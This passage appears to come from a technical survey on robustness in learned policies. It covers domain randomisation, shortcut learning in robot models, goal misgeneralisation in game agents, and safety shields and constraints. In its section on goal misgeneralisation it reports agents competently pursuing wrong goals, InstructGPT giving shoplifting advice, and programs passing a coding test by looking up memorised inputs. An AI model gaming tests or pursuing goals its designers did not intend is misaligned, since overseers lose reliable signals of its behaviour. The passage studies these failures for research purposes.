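The policies trained on a fixed scene had apparently learned to look for something red, and a red cube misled them most of the time. Randomising colours and textures largely fixed this and also helped with reflections. As with photographs, it did not reliably protect against changes the randomisation had left out, in this case dim light and a moved camera.

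In the last test, the Jaco policy trained with randomisation could manage without seeing its own arm, presumably because it used the joint sensors instead. The Fetch policy trained in the same way could not. Random colours don't hide where the arm is, so the image of the arm was still a usable cue. (Dai and colleagues note that an invisible robot is also simply unfamiliar, which could explain some of the failures.)

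Unlike colour, the camera's position changes which movement is correct for a given image, so a policy can't ignore it and has to infer where the camera is. The same is true of most physical parameters.

### Physics and the value of memory

Suppose a robot has to push a puck onto a mark ten times, and the puck returns to the start after each push. The floor is either slippery or rough, with equal probability, and both look the same. Each push earns the following reward:

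| Push | Slippery floor | Rough floor |
|---|---|---|
| Soft | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Hard | 0 | 1 |

A policy without memory receives the same image before every push, so it can't distinguish between the two floors. Always pushing softly earns 10 points on one floor and none on the other, an average of 5. The policy does best by always choosing the medium push, which earns 6 points on either floor.

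A policy with memory can start with a medium push, observe how far the puck slides, and choose the right push for the other nine. That earns 0.6 + 9 = 9.6 points on either floor. With 100 pushes instead of ten, it still falls only 0.4 points short of a perfect score, whereas the policy without memory falls 40 short.

Training favours a policy that identifies the floor, because doing so raises the average return, so nobody has to program this behaviour. In practice, the makers use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of earlier observations from one step to the next. The policy can't assume one value of friction, but unlike with randomised colour, it still benefits from finding out the current value. Similarly, a model can use an X-ray machine's exposure setting to interpret the brightness of an image.

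### A guarantee for the real robot

Chen and colleagues proved that a policy trained in this way can do well in reality without any real practice. They measure the sim-to-real gap:

gap = the best expected return any policy could achieve in reality − the expected return of the trained policy in reality

Their basic theorem concerns M simulated worlds and episodes of H steps, and it rests on these assumptions:

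- One of the M worlds behaves exactly like reality, though nobody knows which.
- In every world, some policy can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average, so no mistake is permanent.
- All the worlds are equally likely in training, and training finds the policy with the highest average return among all policies, including those with memory.

Under these assumptions, the gap is at most a constant times D√(M³H log(MH)), so the limit on the loss per step shrinks as the episode gets longer. Ignoring the logarithm, going from 100 steps to 10,000 cuts this limit to a tenth, because √H grows tenfold and the number of steps a hundredfold. If every two worlds differ clearly in the effect of at least one action, the bound on the gap grows only with powers of log H, because the policy can identify the world and then act optimally, as with the puck.

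The proof constructs a policy that explores and adapts, and shows that its gap is at most some number C in every world. The trained policy has the highest average return, so its average gap is also at most C, and its gaps over all M worlds add up to at most M × C. No gap is negative, because no policy can beat the best one, so the gap in the one real world is at most M × C.

This result requires both randomisation and memory. Without randomisation, the policy may never have trained in a world like the real one, and it needs memory to adapt. Some loss is unavoidable, because for any policy there is a set of worlds in which the gap is at least a constant times √(DMH).

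The second assumption excludes robots that can make permanent mistakes, such as falling down a staircase. For these robots, the gap may grow in proportion to H, the worst possible rate. A robot can safely find out how slippery the floor is by trying a push only if a wrong push does no lasting harm, which is one reason to limit its actions as well.

### Choosing the range

If the range is too narrow, the real world lies outside it and the theorem doesn't apply. The policy may then have learned to rely on a value of friction that the real floor doesn't have. Making every range very wide makes this less likely, but it has drawbacks too.

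In the puck example, suppose the makers add an icy floor, as likely as each of the other two, on which a soft push earns 1 point and anything harder sends the puck off the table and ends the episode. For a policy without memory, the medium push now averages 4 points and the soft push 6.7. Training therefore produces a policy that always pushes softly and earns nothing if the real floor is rough. A policy with memory also becomes more cautious and starts with a soft push, but its score on the rough floor falls only from 9.6 to 9.

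Chen and colleagues' theorem for continuous ranges has the same trade-off. Its main term is divided by the probability that a random draw lands close to reality. Suppose there are five parameters, and a tenth of each one's range counts as close. A draw is then close on all five once in 100,000 times. Doubling the width of every range makes such a draw 32 times rarer and the main term 32 times larger. The theorem gives only an upper limit on the gap, and a policy may do much better if it can apply what it learned in one world to others.

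Wide ranges also make training harder. Dai and colleagues found that policies needed more training when appearance varied. If many of the worlds are so difficult that early attempts never succeed, those attempts earn no reward and the policy has little to learn from.

A policy can fail on a setting inside the randomised range if that setting rarely comes up in training. Policies for the Jaco robot arm that had no joint sensors did almost perfectly on randomised scenes but succeeded only 65% of the time with the simulator's plain standard look. Dai and colleagues had expected the random looks to cover the plain one, and they suggest the policies had overfitted to the random visuals.

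### Fitting the draws to recordings of the real robot

Instead of guessing the ranges, the makers can estimate them from recordings of the real robot. Fickinger, Bendahi and Russell (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization*, analyse this approach. Each recorded transition consists of a state, an action and the state that followed. The method chooses the distribution p under which the recordings are most probable:

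best p = the p that maximises the sum, over all recorded transitions, of log(average over ξ from p of P(next state | state, action, ξ))

In their analysis p is a bell curve with an adjustable centre and spread. The policy then trains on draws from the fitted p.

They prove that as the number of recordings grows, the centre of p approaches the true parameters and its spread shrinks to zero. A draw from p therefore becomes more likely to land close to reality. Chen and colleagues' guarantee weakens when ranges are wide because this probability is then low. The proof assumes that some setting of the simulator can reproduce reality exactly, the parameters lie within known limits, the simulated outcomes change smoothly enough with the parameters, and only the true setting fits the recordings.

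The last assumption depends on what the robot did while it was being recorded. Suppose it pushed a box along the floor, and the box accelerated at F/m − 10f, where F is the force in newtons, m the mass in kilograms and f the coefficient of friction. With a force of 10 newtons, a box of 1 kg with friction 0.5 accelerates at 5 metres per second squared, and so does a box of 1.25 kg with friction 0.3. Recordings of this push can't distinguish the two boxes. A second push with a force of 20 can, because the accelerations are then 15 and 13. Fickinger and colleagues prove that with incomplete recordings, the method narrows p only to the set of distributions that fit the recordings equally well.

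The theorems hold in the limit of unlimited data and don't establish how many recordings a particular robot needs. Fickinger and colleagues cite DROPO, an earlier method of this kind, as evidence that the approach works in practice. DROPO transferred better than uniform randomisation on standard benchmarks.

Fitting the simulator too closely to the recordings is also risky. Even if no setting matches reality, as with the gripper whose fingers sink into objects, the method converges on the settings that best reproduce the recordings. As the spread of settings shrinks, training comes closer to using a single simulated world, and the policy can again exploit that world's errors.

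### Shortcuts in recorded demonstrations

Many recent robot policies learn from demonstrations rather than by trial and error in a simulator. A generalist robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction, and learns to imitate demonstrations from many laboratories. Its developers can't randomly generate a new world for each demonstration, so accidental links between scene and task stay in the data.

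In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025), Xing, Luo and colleagues studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million robot episodes. In a simulated test, they asked three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three kept trying to pick up a can of Coke, a task from a different part of the collection. The team measured 27 of the collection's sub-datasets and found much less variety within each than in ordinary image collections, and hardly any visual overlap between them. A laboratory typically records a few tasks in one or two rooms with the cameras in fixed places, so the look of the scene indicates the likely task.

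Xing and colleagues measure this link on a scale from 0, where the viewpoint carries no information about the task, to 1, where each determines the other. For two equally large sub-datasets that have neither viewpoints nor tasks in common, they prove that

link = 4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of viewpoints and tasks within both sub-datasets, in bits. If each has one viewpoint and one task, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, every one of the four terms is 2 bits, C is 8, and the link falls to 0.33. But the viewpoint still reveals which sub-dataset an image comes from, and so rules out half of the tasks. Only overlap between the sub-datasets removes that information.

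The team tested this on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned π0, a generalist policy pretrained on large robot datasets, on two sets of demonstrations, each with its own camera position and its own object. Then they swapped the camera positions. The policy often ignored the instruction and carried out the task it had been shown from that camera position. As one remedy, the team added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions. As another, they used an image generator to produce a view of every scene from the other camera's position.

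| Training data | Shortcut score (0 is best) | Success after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Two separate sets | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object filmed from both positions | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views | 0.15 | 55% |

The third object connected the two sets of demonstrations. If it appears in half of each set, the link between viewpoint and object falls from 1 to 0.4. This was enough to stop the policy from relying on the viewpoint, even though the original two objects were still tied to their camera positions. Generated views did less well but needed no new recordings. In another experiment, the team used software to swap objects between images, which cut the shortcut score on a real robot from 0.8 to about 0.25.

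Controlled experiments in simulation supported the same conclusion. Three policies trained on very uniform sub-datasets failed every time the team reversed the pairing of viewpoint and object position. They began to succeed once the team increased the variety within each sub-dataset or moved the two sub-datasets closer together. However, more varied object positions did not help one of the policies, which receives no written instructions.

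Variety on its own can also make results worse. When Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint, one policy's success rate on new pairings of task and viewpoint dropped to zero. The extra viewpoints depended on the task, so they added shortcuts instead of removing them.

Xing and colleagues tested the remedies on a few tasks, not on the full collection. They don't identify which shortcuts the policies trained on the full collection use.

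### Directing attention to the relevant part of the image

Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, leave the scenes unchanged and train the policy to focus on the relevant parts of each image. People first marked the robot and the relevant objects in recorded scenes. A small network learned from these examples to produce a mask for any image and instruction, with values near 1 for relevant areas and near 0 elsewhere.

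The mask doesn't black out anything. The policy still receives the whole image, and the mask only affects fine-tuning, through a second term in the loss:

loss = error in the actions + λ × mismatch between the policy's attention and the mask

Attention here means how strongly the network relies on each part of the image, and λ sets the weight of the second term. The two goals often conflict. In one run, the method removed the conflicting part of the attention correction in 11,152 of 20,000 training steps, and training became unstable without this safeguard. The finished policy runs without the mask.

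The team fine-tuned four robot models on eight simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and making coffee, with 500 demonstrations each. They then tested the models in the familiar scene and with three to five irrelevant objects on the table. The results table gives success rates averaged over the eight tasks.

| Model | Familiar scene: ordinary / with masks | Added objects: ordinary / with masks |
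|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 78% / 82% | 34% / 64% |
| OpenVLA | 61% / 65% | 27% / 50% |
| π0.5 | 83% / 88% | 41% / 71% |
| Motus | 86% / 89% | 53% / 79% |

Sun and colleagues tested π0.5 on a real arm in five tasks, with 30 attempts per task and condition. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, fine-tuning with masks raised average success from 27% to 53% with distractions and from 60% to 69% in the familiar scene. In one task, the robot had to put a folded garment into a cabinet whose right door had stayed closed in every demonstration. With that door open, the robot succeeded in 23% of attempts after ordinary fine-tuning and 53% after fine-tuning with masks.

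The success rates are better evidence than the attention maps, because the policy was trained directly to match its attention to human-drawn masks. The overlap between the two rose from 0.17 to 0.93 in familiar scenes. The test, which adds clutter to see whether the policy is easily distracted, is also easier in one respect than the one Xing and colleagues used. They swapped the cameras so that a known shortcut pointed to the wrong task.

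Like background replacement, masks can't remove a shortcut on the object itself. They also depend on people's judgement of what matters, and Sun and colleagues expect them to fail when it is unclear what is relevant, when objects are largely hidden, or when scenes are unlike those people marked.

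## Randomising where the goal is

When Xing and colleagues swapped the cameras on their robot arm, the policy still moved the arm competently but often carried out the wrong task, because the shortcut had determined which task it performed. This kind of failure is easier to study in video games, where researchers can place the object that earns the reward wherever they like.

CoinRun is a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ran past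 the coin to the end of the level.

In training, running to the right and going for the coin earned the same reward, so the agents could use the coin's usual position as a shortcut. The levels differed in layout and obstacles, which forced the agents to learn general skills. But the coin's position never varied, and it was the one feature that would have distinguished the two goals.

### Intact skills and the wrong goal

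Goal misgeneralisation has two parts. In the new situation, the agent earns little of the intended reward, and it still acts capably towards some other goal. To make the second part measurable, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a recorded run. In one, the agent pursues a reward from a list of candidates. In the other, it follows a fixed rule that turns each observation into an action. The run counts as goal-directed if

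P(run | some goal) > P(run | some fixed rule)

where each side averages over all the candidates of its kind. The team checked this on scripted runs in a small grid. Runs that headed for the place where the goal used to be had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed. For runs that followed one memorised path and otherwise moved at random, the probability was 7%. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger games, so in CoinRun the team inferred the goal from the agents' behaviour. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out another gap, which is that the definition does not specify how low the reward has to be.

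Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, also require that the agent be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation. An agent that falls into every pit in the new levels doesn't qualify, because it is merely incompetent. Their definition applies to any learning system, whatever happens inside it, because an agent "has" a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing the corresponding task well.

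Goal misgeneralisation is a different problem from a wrongly written reward. In goal misgeneralisation the reward is correct, and the agent scores badly by it once conditions change. If the designers of CoinRun had rewarded the agent for the distance it travelled to the right, an agent that ran past the coin would have scored well. The programs that passed a coding test by looking up memorised inputs were a case of a wrongly written reward, because the test rewarded them for doing so.

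An agent that competently pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that fails to act competently. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a certain order and could learn the order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and achieved little. When they instead replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that partner and did far worse than an agent that moved at random. It kept following even though it could observe the penalties it was collecting. Unlike most examples in the literature, this agent was not designed to demonstrate the failure.

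It can be hard to tell which goal an agent has learned. In CoinRun, there is a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so agents that moved right might have been heading for the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this with a wall that the agent could pass through. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right. The training system's critic, which predicts how much reward is still to come, gave its highest predictions just before the wall, and seeing a coin made no clear difference to them. The critic had therefore learned to use the wall as a substitute for the coin, while the agent had learned to move right.

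### How often the coin has to move

Langosco and colleagues then trained a series of agents with the coin in a random place in some share of the levels. They counted two kinds of failure:

- In a failure of capability, the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end. The team measured this on levels like those in training.
- In goal misgeneralisation, the agent misses the coin and reaches the end. The team measured this on levels with randomly placed coins.

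An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so the team also measured how often the agent ran into the coin when it was invisible.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralisation, and larger shares reduced it further. Even agents trained only with the coin at the end of the level missed it somewhat less often than the invisible-coin baseline, so they may not have ignored it completely. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and found almost no difference in reward between visible and invisible coins.

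The effect of so few levels is surprising at first, because an agent that ignores the coin loses little reward. If levels with random placement make up 2% of training, and the agent still hits the coin by accident in half of them, it loses only 1% of the reward. But an agent that goes for the coin loses nothing, because the coin marks the reward in every level. In the bird example, by contrast, the bird's appearance was sometimes misleading, so a classifier gained accuracy by keeping some weight on a partly randomised background.

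In the replication, Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position in every level, but only within a limited range. An agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of each level learned to collect coins anywhere in a level, including the four fifths where it had never seen one. Randomisation therefore only had to make running to the end an unreliable way of getting the coin, and did not have to cover every position the coin might take in use.

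A maze game needed more variation. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner, and the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and enlarged the region from one experiment to the next. As the region grew, the mouse did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but it kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. The amount of randomisation that works in one game is therefore a poor guide to how much another game needs.

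### A yellow gem or a red line

Randomising the goal's position does not help if the agent can recognise the goal in two ways, such as by colour or by shape. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze, and also varied the maze's size, layout and background textures. When they tested the agent in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102 runs, not counting runs where the line blocked the way to the gem.

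Colour and shape had always occurred together, so nothing in training showed which one mattered. The designers had randomised position, layout, size and texture, but not colour. Whether the agent's choice was wrong depends on what the designers wanted. If they wanted lines, they could have trained it with lines of many colours and with yellow objects that gave no reward.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found that the result had a more accidental cause than a general preference for colour over shape. They built a simpler version of the maze, which cut each training run from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained more than 1,000 agents. In one experiment, they trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line and varied only the random seed between them, which sets the network's initial parameters and the selection of training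 levels. Most agents later preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green, many preferred the line and others still preferred the gem.

A computer stores an image as a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using only the green channel, where a green line looks the same and a red line is much harder to see. Which channel an agent uses is a matter of chance. To test this explanation, Ramanauskas and Şimşek gave their agents a choice between a red and a green line on a black background. The agents' preferences there accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they chose the yellow gem over the red line. Some of the apparent preference for a colour or a shape was therefore a preference for a channel, although much remains unexplained.

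They also trained 512 agents to reach a white line. Only one was highly capable and also strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who trained and tested a single agent could easily have missed that this preference was possible, or have thought it was typical.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency in a different maze. They trained agents to reach objects with a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Shape usually affected the agents' choices more than colour did. The choices were also consistent enough that object scores based on some of the pairs correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents can therefore have orderly preferences between objects that never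 appeared together in training, but neither experiment supports a general rule about whether colour or shape will have more influence.

### Training on the levels with the largest regret

Moving the coin or recolouring the line requires the designers to know what to vary. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied a way of letting the training process find the important levels. It relies on regret, which measures how far an agent falls short in a given level:

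regret = the best expected return any policy could achieve in the level − the expected return of the agent's policy

A mouse that always runs to the corner of a maze has no regret when the cheese is there, but large regret when the cheese is elsewhere. A training process that looks for levels with large regret will therefore tend to find those where the wrong goal fails, even if nobody has thought of that goal.

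Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that domain randomisation, which maximises the average return, can produce a policy that pursues the wrong goal when the levels that distinguish the two goals are rare. Suppose the return in every level lies between 0 and 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training levels. A mouse that always runs to the corner does as well as possible in all the other levels, so on average it loses at most α compared with the best policy. In practice, training stops at a policy whose average return is within some small amount ε of the best. If α is 1% and ε is 2%, training can therefore produce a mouse that always runs to the corner. If the cheese is away from the corner in 90% of the mazes the mouse faces after training, and it loses more than 0.8 in each of them, its average loss exceeds 0.72. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but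 not how likely it is.

The alternative is to minimise the largest regret over all levels, which is called minimax regret. In the basic version of the theorem, the policy observes the whole level, so some policy is optimal in every level and has a largest regret of zero. A policy within ε of this minimum has a regret of at most ε in each level, so its average regret is at most ε however often each level comes up in use.

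Choosing the levels with the lowest return doesn't work, though it would be simpler. If walls cut the mouse off from the cheese, every policy gets zero return, so training would concentrate on unsolvable mazes, even though the regret in them is zero. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried training for the lowest return, the agents did not become competent in any levels.

Two existing methods approximate minimax regret. Prioritised level replay keeps a collection of the levels with the largest estimated regret and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same and also makes random changes to the levels in the collection, such as adding a wall, to find more levels with high regret. Both methods require the best possible return in a level, usually estimated as the highest return the agent has achieved there. As an idealised comparison, the team also calculated the true value, for example from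 the shortest path to the cheese.

They compared these methods with domain randomisation in three grid games, varying the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from the wrong one. The last column gives roughly what share of these levels domain randomisation needed to avoid goal misgeneralisation.

| Game | Intended goal | Wrong goal | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | 10% |
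| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests with keys | Collect keys too | 10% |

In the first game, all the regret-based methods succeeded with a share of 1%, and some succeeded with less. ACCEL with the true regret succeeded in all three games at every share above zero that the team tried, down to one level in 100,000. The advantage required about twice the computing time. Some of the policies still failed when the cheese was in certain positions.

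The results were less reliable with estimated regret. In the game with keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than domain randomisation. The levels that matter in this game have many keys and few chests, and an agent rarely achieves a high return in them by chance. The highest return so far is therefore well below what is possible, so the estimated regret is small and ACCEL does not choose these levels when it should.

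When the share was zero, the methods also failed, because they had no such levels to select. The exception was a version of ACCEL whose random changes could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests. It prevented goal misgeneralisation even when every original level had the cheese in the corner, but somebody had to build a level editor that could move the cheese. Designers using this method don't need to know which adjustable feature matters, but the agent could still use a feature that nobody made adjustable as a shortcut.

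Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is correct in the unusual levels. In the yellow line example, the designers would have to include mazes with red lines and yellow gems and decide which object earns the reward. A reward written only for ordinary levels might be wrong in the unusual levels that this kind of training selects.

### Working out the possible goals from unlabelled levels

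Sometimes the new levels are available but the reward in them is not. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, address this case with a method they call concept extrapolation. It looks for several goals that fit the training data equally well but lead to different behaviour in new situations. Their agent went through these steps:

1. It trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, with the coin at the right-hand end and the usual reward.
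2. It explored 50 new levels with randomly placed coins, mostly by moving right, and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. It received no reward.
3. An algorithm compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate rewards. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to reaching the coin.
4. A person looked at one typical image for each candidate and chose the right one.
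5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on the new kind of level, with the chosen candidate as its reward.

The person's choice supplies information that the training data lack. Because there are only two candidates, the person gives a single yes-or-no answer, which is far less input than labelling each new level would require.

The team tested the result on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The simple baseline is a program that always moves right while randomly choosing to run, jump or move down.

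| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Simple baseline | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Concept extrapolation without human choice | 65.42% |
| Concept extrapolation with human choice | 71.70% |

When no human chose between the two candidate rewards, the agent maximised their average. That helps in CoinRun, where the agent can often both go right and collect the coin. Averaging would not settle the choice between a gem and a line if touching either one ended the game.

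The ordinary agent's small lead over the baseline probably came from avoiding monsters and pits. The agent with the human choice beat the baseline by 16.2 percentage points but still missed more than a quarter of the coins. In one example, it turned back for a coin, while the ordinary agent kept jumping against the wall at the end. Armstrong and colleagues don't report how an agent trained with the true reward on the same levels would do, so it is unclear how much of the remaining failure comes from pursuing the wrong goal and how much from a lack of skill.

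The algorithm is proprietary, so other groups can't reproduce step 3, on which the rest of the method depends. The team tested the method in only one game, where one of the two candidate goals happened to be the intended one. If neither had been, the person could only have chosen between two wrong goals. The method also requires examples of the new situation before the agent is in use, but not their rewards.

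### From game agents to language models

The agents in these games were small networks that learned one simple task from scratch. The studies of coins, gems, regret and training order did not test language models. Shah and colleagues included two language models, both from before 2023.

In the first case, Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, received a prompt containing ten sample conversations about sums with unknown quantities, such as j + o − 6. In each sample, the model asked for the two missing values and then gave the answer. Gopher then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when a sum had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it often asked an unnecessary question like "What's 6?" before answering, although the instructions told it to give the answer once it had all the values. In the samples, asking for the missing values had always meant asking at least one question,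 just as the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The samples were only in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show what further training would do.

The second case, InstructGPT, is less clear. OpenAI had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on how to shoplift. Shah and colleagues suggest that most of its training questions were innocent, so being informative earned the same reward as being helpful without causing harm. However, its raters had instructions to put helpfulness first. They may have preferred such advice, in which case the reward was at fault. Researchers can look up what the training rewarded when the goal is a coin, but with human ratings it may be impossible to tell a misgeneralised goal from a flawed reward.

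Language models also go through several stages of training, often with different aims, while most of the game agents had only one. Brown and Young studied the effect of a second stage by training 298 agents in their mazes, many of them first on one object and then on another. Agents continued to value the first object's features after the second stage, even when those features were no longer related to the reward. If both objects had the same colour, for example, the agents came to value that colour more and learned less about the second object's shape. An early goal can therefore survive later training and make a new one harder to learn.

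A simple model with 57 parameters predicted these preferences from an agent's training history. It worked for agents with two stages of training even when Brown and Young had fitted it only to agents with one. A similar method for language models would help developers anticipate which goals a planned series of training stages might produce. Brown and Young cite experiments in which language models behaved badly in many situations after fine-tuning on a narrow task, but those experiments do not offer a way to predict the result from the training. Their model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, which suits coloured shapes but may not suit more complex goals. They tested one type of network in one kind of maze and leave other networks, other tasks and longer series of stages to future work.

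The experiments with random seeds are even harder to transfer. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained hundreds of agents that differed only in their seed, which they consider infeasible for the largest AI models. A developer who has trained such a model once can test how it behaves, but the results might not hold for another model trained the same way with a different seed.

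## Rules that restrict what a learned system may do

Training on levels with randomly placed coins changes which goal a game-playing agent learns, whereas rules on actions limit what the agent can do in pursuit of its goal without changing the goal. A rule that keeps a CoinRun agent out of pits works whether the agent is heading for the coin or for the end of the level, so the fact that the agent obeys the rule is no evidence that it has the right goal.

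The designers first write a specification, a formal statement of which behaviour is acceptable. They can enforce it with four devices, which act at different points:

| Device | When it acts | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Action mask | Before each choice | Single actions |
| Replacing shield | After each choice | Single actions |
| Constrained optimisation | During training | The average cost of the policy |
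| Seldonian algorithm | Before release | The risk of releasing a model that does too much harm |

### Masks and replacements

An action mask sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the policy chooses. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, give the formula, which in words is

new probability of an action = old probability × S / Z

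where S is 1 for an allowed action and 0 for a forbidden one, and Z is the sum of the old probabilities of all allowed actions. Suppose a policy would step right with a probability of 70%, step left with 20% and stand still with 10%. If the mask forbids stepping right, Z is 0.3, and the other two probabilities rise to 67% and 33%. If the mask forbids everything, a default policy takes over.

A replacing shield lets the policy choose first and intervenes only if the choice is unsafe. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) call both devices shields. They also let the policy rank several actions. The shield then carries out the first safe one, and picks an action itself only if all the ranked actions are unsafe. A replacing shield also works with a finished policy, because the policy itself does not have to change.

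Designers have to decide what the agent should learn during training when the shield replaces its action. Suppose the agent chooses to step off a ledge and the shield makes it stop instead. The designers can penalise the step or credit it with the reward that stopping earned. If they credit it, a choice that would be fatal without the shield can become part of the best policy. A penalty discourages such choices but doesn't guarantee that the final policy avoids them, so the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

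### A limit on the average cost

Constrained optimisation builds the limit into the training objective. Each step has a cost as well as a reward, for example 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. Training then looks for

best policy = the policy that maximises E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

where E stands for the average over episodes and d is the limit. (Some versions count later rewards and costs for less than earlier ones.)

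Suppose a delivery robot has two routes. The fast one earns 10 points per trip but leads to a collision on 4% of trips. The slow one earns 8 points and never leads to a collision. If a rule limits the average collision rate to 1%, the best policy takes the fast route on a quarter of trips and earns 8.5 points per trip on average. The robot still collides on an average of one trip in 100, because the rule limits only the average rate.

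A common way to solve such a problem is to set a penalty λ for each unit of cost and train the agent to maximise reward − λ × cost. Training raises the penalty when the average cost is above the limit and lowers it when the average is below. In the example, the penalty settles around 50 points per collision. The fast route then loses 0.04 × 50 = 2 points per trip, which cancels its advantage.

The cost limit doesn't stop any particular action, and the agent may have to cause collisions to find out which actions lead to them. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024) point out in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments* that these methods ensure safety only if training converges, whereas a shield does not depend on what the policy has learned. Shperberg and colleagues note that if the limit is lowered to zero, the agent may avoid mistakes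 in ways that earn very little reward, such as not moving at all.

### A statistical test before release

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, proposed Seldonian algorithms, named after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. Such an algorithm must satisfy

Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ

Here D is the data, a is the algorithm, a(D) is the model it produces, and g measures undesirable behaviour. For example, if the model may do harm in at most 5% of cases, g is the model's true rate of harm minus 0.05. δ is the accepted risk that the algorithm releases a model that breaks this limit.

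*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies the idea to language models:

1. The algorithm splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses one part to find a candidate model.
3. It runs the candidate on the other part and calculates an upper bound on its harm that holds with probability 1 − δ.
4. It releases the candidate if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

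Suppose the limit is 5%, δ is also 5%, and the model does harm in 3% of the test cases. With 1,000 test cases, the allowance for chance, calculated as in the earlier bound for edited inputs, is 3.9 percentage points. The upper bound is therefore 6.9%, so the algorithm withholds the model. If the rate is still 3% with 5,000 test cases, the bound falls to 4.7% and the model passes. A model can fail because it is harmful or because there are too few data to show that it isn't. It will also fail if the user sets limits that no model can meet at once, as with some definitions of fairness.

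Thomas and colleagues tested the approach on records of 43,303 students, using nine entrance exams to predict their average grades in their first three semesters at university. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women. According to UMass' *AI Safety*, the research team's website, the gap was about 0.3 points on a four-point scale. The user of the Seldonian algorithm had limited the gap to 0.05 points with 95% confidence. The algorithm met this limit and never returned "No Solution Found".

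A second experiment concerned insulin doses for a simulated person with type 1 diabetes. The algorithm had to improve on an existing treatment without making dangerously low blood sugar more common. The user only had to recognise low blood sugar in past records, not know which doses would cause it. In 200 trials, the algorithm never proposed a treatment that made low blood sugar more common, and it needed only three to six months of data to find improvements. A standard algorithm often proposed harmful treatments, even though its reward included a penalty for low blood sugar.

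The limit in the insulin experiment is relative to the old treatment and applies to the average over many days. A new treatment that passes can still cause low blood sugar on a particular day, because nothing checks the individual doses. The bound also holds only for cases like those in the test data, which must be fresh for each candidate. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) adds that a Seldonian algorithm can certify the model it returns but cannot regulate a model that somebody else has already trained, which a shield can do.

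### Building a shield

A shield has to forbid dangerous actions early enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the edge. Their method for finding these actions comes down to the following steps:

1. Write the specification.
2. Build a model that lists, for each state and action, every state that could follow.
3. Mark the states that violate the specification.
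4. Mark every further state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
5. Repeat step 4 until it adds nothing new.
6. Allow an action only if none of its possible outcomes is a marked state.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor of six cells, numbered 0 to 5. Cell 5 is a drop, and the specification forbids entering it. Cell 4 is ice, so whatever the robot does there, it slides into cell 5. A step right moves the robot one or two cells, and a step left moves it one cell. A wall at cell 0 stops it from going further left.

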